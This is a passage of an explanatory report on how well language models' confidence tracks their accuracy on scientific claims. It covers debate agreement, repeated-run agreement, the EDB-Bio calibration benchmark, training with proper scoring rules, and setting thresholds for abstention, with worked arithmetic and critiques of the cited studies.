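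This can happen in Choi and colleagues' model, in which debate leaves the average belief in the right answer unchanged. Suppose that this belief starts at 60% and the agents always end up unanimous. They then agree on the right answer in about six debates in ten and on the wrong one in the other four, so agreement rises to 100% while accuracy stays at 60%. Independent answers don't have this problem, because the agents can't adopt one another's mistakes.

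Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, tested whether token probabilities could identify flawed arguments in a debate between two agents. One agent, the Constructor, argued for a score for an essay or short answer, and the other, the Auditor, looked for weaknesses in that argument. A separate language model then graded each agent's reasoning and flagged critical failures. The agents' token probabilities identified the flagged arguments with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. This means that a flagged argument showed lower confidence than an unflagged one in about 80% of pairs for the Constructor, but only 63% for the Auditor.

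A program that flags low token probabilities would therefore miss a larger share of the bad criticism than of the bad arguments being criticised. This may be because critics repeat phrases from the text they criticise, and models assign higher probabilities to phrases already in the prompt. These results come from essay scoring and use another model's judgment of the reasoning as the target, so they don't show how well token probabilities would identify wrong verdicts on scientific claims.

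### Agreement over repeated runs

Repeated runs of one model avoid the effects of persuasion, but they can still agree on a mistake. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly in every run and gets the other 20 wrong because it misreads the same sentence each time. Ten runs would agree on all 100 claims, so their agreement would not help identify the 20 mistakes.

This happens in practice. All seven models in Sun and colleagues' experiment on conflicting evidence had some wrong verdicts that they gave every time.

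Disagreement between repeated runs is more informative than agreement. If a model answers "supported" in six runs and "contradicted" in four, at least four of the ten answers are wrong. A team can therefore use disagreement as a reason to check a verdict, but should not trust a verdict because the runs agree. When randomness in the output is turned off, agreement is almost guaranteed.

### A test with biological hypotheses

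The largest recent test of confidence on scientific evidence asks for a probability instead of a verdict. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built EDB-Bio from published results in three areas:

- how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells
- which genes cancer cells need in order to grow
- which genetic variants are associated with human traits.

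A typical hypothesis is that a given drug raises the activity of a given gene in a given line of cancer cells. One real experiment tested that hypothesis directly, and its result decides whether the hypothesis counts as true. Instead of this experiment, the model sees up to 16 related results, such as the effect of the same drug on the same gene in other cells, mixed with irrelevant ones. It then states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

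The dataset has 96,000 hypotheses for training and another 6,000 for the main test, split equally between the three areas. Half of the hypotheses in each area are true, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers queried Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, without training them on the task. They also trained their own set of models, Ibis0, from Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

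| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.239 |
| Ibis0, states a probability | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.066 |

Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one in about three quarters of pairs, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The 95% intervals for the frontier models' Brier scores were 0.269 to 0.285 for Opus 5 and 0.279 to 0.296 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models were clearly worse. Igoe and colleagues describe these scores only as not significantly better than the constant's.

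Results varied by topic. On genetic variants, Opus 5 beat the constant prediction with a Brier score of 0.202. On the genes that cancer cells need, both frontier models ranked hypotheses well (AUROC of about 0.80) but had Brier scores above 0.25.

### Underconfident in one sense, overconfident in another

Igoe and colleagues call the frontier models underconfident because, in EDB-Bio, the models set the probability that a hypothesis is true too low. This need not conflict with the overconfidence in Shin's results, where confidence refers to a verdict, whatever that verdict is. For example, a model that gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.1 is 90% sure that the hypothesis is false.

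The Brier scores show that the frontier models were overconfident in the usual sense. Convert each forecast into an answer, "true" or "false", and let c be the model's confidence in the likelier one. If a share a of the answers given with confidence c are right, their Brier score is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c².

If a model states confidence c, above 0.5, and is right a fraction a of the time, its expected Brier score exceeds 0.25 only if a < (c + 0.5)/2. For example, a model that is 80% sure scores worse than one that always gives a probability of 0.5 if it is right less than 65% of the time. An average score above 0.25 therefore requires accuracy to fall this far below stated confidence for at least some answers. The models were too sure that hypotheses were false.

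It may have been reasonable for the models to give hypotheses a low starting probability. In the drug data, only about 9% of all measurements are significant, but the researchers selected hypotheses so that half would be true. Suppose a set of results is nine times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. If 10% of hypotheses are true, the results move the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. If half are true, the same results give odds of 9:1, or 90%. A model that weighs the evidence correctly but assumes that 10% of hypotheses are true will seem badly calibrated when half of them are.

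Two more tests partly support this explanation. Telling the models to start from a prior probability of 0.5 improved calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. Fitting a simple correction with two adjustable numbers per area to each model's probabilities cut the untrained models' calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 and left their rankings almost unchanged. Much of the calibration error therefore came from the scale of the probabilities. To make the same correction, a user needs hypotheses with known answers and about the same share of true ones as in the intended use.

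The two studies also test different models on different questions. Shin asked GPT-4o, from 2024, about claims that the given evidence often settles. In EDB-Bio, 2026 models predict an experiment they haven't seen, where even an ideal reader would often be unsure. Neither result applies directly to a 2026 model that judges a claim against an abstract.

### How far one result should move a belief

Because EDB-Bio reveals its evidence one result at a time, it can also show whether models change their minds by the right amount. Igoe and colleagues measure each change in log-odds. If a model's probability goes from p₀ to p₁, the weight it gives to the new result is

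w = 10 log₁₀ [ p₁/(1 − p₁) ] − 10 log₁₀ [ p₀/(1 − p₀) ].

A move from 50% to 80% changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a weight of about 6. If such moves are the right size, hypotheses that get them should turn out true at about four times the odds of hypotheses that started at the same probability and didn't move. The slope β compares the change that the outcomes justify with the change the model made. It is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if the model overreacts.

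Every model had a β below 1, ranging from 0.13 for Qwen3 answering without reasoning to 0.89 for the version of Ibis0 that states a probability directly. The frontier models fell in between. With a β of 0.13, a model that raised its probability from 50% to 80% should have raised it only to about 55%.

Some of this apparent overreaction is noise. A model that generates text may give a slightly different probability each time, and the researchers used one answer per step. These random differences look like updates that the outcomes don't justify, which lowers β. The classifier version of Ibis0 has no such randomness and still had a β of only 0.41, so noise can't explain all of the overreaction.

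The models overreacted to single results, but this didn't make them learn more from the evidence as a whole. After 16 results, Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average weight of 1.39, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%. On the genes that cancer cells need, neither frontier model improved by a clear margin. Models also disagreed with experts about which results matter. For the drug hypotheses, Opus 5 relied disproportionately on a summary of the drug's effect on the whole genome, compared with measurements of the gene in question.

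### Training a model to give honest probabilities

The researchers trained Ibis0 with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating its true belief. The Brier score is one such rule. If a hypothesis has a chance q of being true and the model states p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

If a model states confidence p in an answer that has probability q of being right, the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the error is lowest at p = q. A reward for right answers alone doesn't depend on p, so it gives the model no reason to distinguish 60% confidence from 95%.

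Two versions of Ibis0 state a probability in text, one of them after written reasoning. The classifier version replaces the part of the model that generates text with a single numerical output, and learns from a related rule, cross-entropy. It had the best Brier score (0.177) and AUROC (0.820), but about twice the calibration error of the two text versions. After training, written reasoning didn't help, and the version that used it had a worse Brier score (0.207) than the one that answered immediately (0.193).

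Part of the classifier's success did not come from reading evidence. On genetic variants, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any results, and seeing 16 results raised that by only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, which means the training data can contain nearly the same association as the test.

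They also trained classifiers on two areas and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking. Half of the hypotheses in every area are true, so a classifier could get the average probability right in a new area even if its skill at weighing evidence did not transfer. On genetic variants, the classifier trained on the other two areas had a Brier score of 0.299, worse than the constant. A team should therefore test a trained model in a new field before adopting it there.

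Better probabilities can still be useful if a program acts on them. Another test hid the results of 16 experiments, and the program chose which one to reveal first by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty. Its first choice gained 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 when a language model picked directly. Ibis0 did no better than the frontier models when asked to pick directly. The comparison favours the program, because the classifier that guided its choices also measured the gain. The program was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 when measured by belief in the right answer.

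### Setting the threshold for abstention

To abstain is to withhold a verdict, usually so that a person can check the claim instead. Suppose that a check costs A, a wrong verdict costs W, and a verdict has probability p of being right. Accepting the verdict is cheaper on average if (1 − p)W < A, that is, if

p > 1 − A/W.

If a mistake costs four times as much as a check, the team should accept verdicts with a probability above 0.75 and check the others. For the five verdicts above, this rule accepts A, B and C and sends D and E to a person. C is wrong, so the total cost equals that of six checks, four for the mistake and two for checking D and E. Accepting everything would cost as much as eight checks, and checking everything would cost only five. Because the model is overconfident, following the rule costs more than checking all five verdicts without using the model.

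A team that has only a ranking can't apply this formula directly, but it can try different thresholds on claims with known answers and plot risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of claims the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For the five verdicts, risk is 40% at full coverage, 25% after dropping E, 33% after dropping D as well, and zero once only A and B remain. The rise from 25% to 33% shows that confidence doesn't rank the verdicts perfectly, because with a perfect ranking risk would never rise as coverage falls.

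Abstaining differs from giving the verdict "not enough evidence", which describes the evidence and which a model can give confidently and correctly. If the drug A report contained no results for younger patients, a good model would confidently answer "not enough evidence", and the team would look for another trial. If the report contained results for both groups but the model couldn't match a number to its group, it should abstain, and a person should reread the report. Merging abstention with "not enough evidence", as Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' agreement rule did, hides whether the team needs another trial or a second reading of the same report.

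### Auditing each condition of a claim

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system that keeps abstention and "not enough evidence" apart. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions, usually two to four, and marks the critical ones.
2. An entailment model compares each condition with every evidence sentence. It records the highest probability of entailment and the highest probability of contradiction, and fixed thresholds turn these into "supported", "contradicted" or "missing".
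3. A rule combines the critical conditions. One contradicted condition is enough to refute the claim, and the claim is supported only if every critical condition is. Anything else gives "not enough evidence".
4. The system calculates a confidence score and abstains, whatever the verdict, if the score is below a threshold.

Abdaljalil and colleagues assume for this design that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting one, and that abstaining carries no penalty. The system would then minimize its total penalty by never answering, so a team that uses it has to set its own penalty for abstaining.

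The system was tested on SciFact's claims and PubMedQA's yes-no-maybe questions with each of six language models, from the small Flan-T5 Large to GPT-5.2. On SciFact, accuracy was 39.5% to 40.5% with all six. The error rate on answered claims fell from about 60% when the system answered every claim to about 55% when it answered 90% of them and 50% when it answered 80%.

Results from two variants of the system imply that every claim in the SciFact test was labeled "not enough evidence", although SciFact also contains supported and contradicted claims. In one variant, the researchers turned off the comparison with the evidence, so the system always gave its default verdict. It scored 100% accuracy with a macro-F1 of 0.333, which is what happens if every test claim has the same label. The other variant had to give a definite answer and scored 0%. The main accuracy of 40% would therefore be only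 the share of claims on which the system answered "not enough evidence", with every firm verdict counted as an error.

Abdaljalil and colleagues call the perfect score degenerate because the default verdict matches the majority label. But the main results use the same labels. The fall in risk shows that the system was more confident in "not enough evidence" than in firm verdicts, but not whether its confidence separates right firm verdicts from wrong ones.

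PubMedQA has a mix of labels and gives a fairer test. The table shows the risk at three levels of coverage.

| Language model in the system | 100% coverage | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
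| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

For all six models, abstaining on the least confident 10% or 20% of questions raised the error rate among the remaining answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the system got about 52 of every 100 questions wrong. When it withheld the 20 least confident answers, the 80 it kept included about 45 mistakes, so only about 7 of the withheld answers were wrong. The most confident answers were still better than the rest, because the average risk over all levels of coverage (the share of questions answered) was lower than the risk at full coverage. But a user would have to withhold far more than a fifth of the answers to benefit. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that abstention substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage.

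They also conclude that abstention matters more than the choice of model. However, the same small entailment model checked the evidence in every test, and a fixed rule gave the verdict. GPT-5.2's 35% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 would answer the questions itself.

Splitting the questions into conditions also seems to have lowered accuracy. The system got 55% of PubMedQA questions right when it treated each one as a single condition, but only 35% when GPT-5.2 wrote the conditions and 37.5% when Mistral Large did. One possible cause is that a single contradicted condition makes the answer "no". If the entailment model wrongly reports a contradiction for 15% of conditions, and these errors are independent, a question with three critical conditions has a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance of at least one false contradiction.

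### One clear condition can hide a doubtful one

The system's confidence score has a weakness that would remain with better labels. For each critical condition i, let mᵢ be the highest entailment probability minus the highest contradiction probability. The score is

confidence = max |mᵢ|,

so it depends only on the clearest condition. Here are invented margins for the drug A claim.

| Condition | Margin |
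|---|---|
| The drug lowers risk in patients over 70 | 0.95 |
| The drug lowers risk in younger patients | 0.93 |
| The reduction is larger in patients over 70 | −0.03 |

The entailment model reads one sentence at a time, so it marks the comparison as missing. The system therefore answers "not enough evidence", although the two groups' results together contradict the claim. The two easy conditions keep its confidence at 0.95 despite the error on the condition that decides the verdict, so it would not abstain at any threshold up to that level.

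Abdaljalil and colleagues discuss two alternatives to using the largest margin as the confidence. Using the smallest margin gives 0.03 here, so the system would abstain. Using the average gives 0.64. They prefer the largest margin because one clear contradiction should be enough for a confident refutation, even if other conditions are uncertain. That argument is sound for refutations but doesn't apply to supported claims, where the weakest condition matters most.

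The score could instead depend on the verdict. For a refutation, it could come from the strongest contradiction, and for a supported claim, from the least well supported critical condition. "Not enough evidence" is harder to score because a margin near zero has several possible causes. The evidence may not address the condition, it may contain sentences on both sides, or, as with drug A, it may settle the condition only when two sentences are read together. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. Before reporting that evidence is missing, the system could give the doubtful condition and the full text to a model that can combine sentences, and abstain if that model disagrees.
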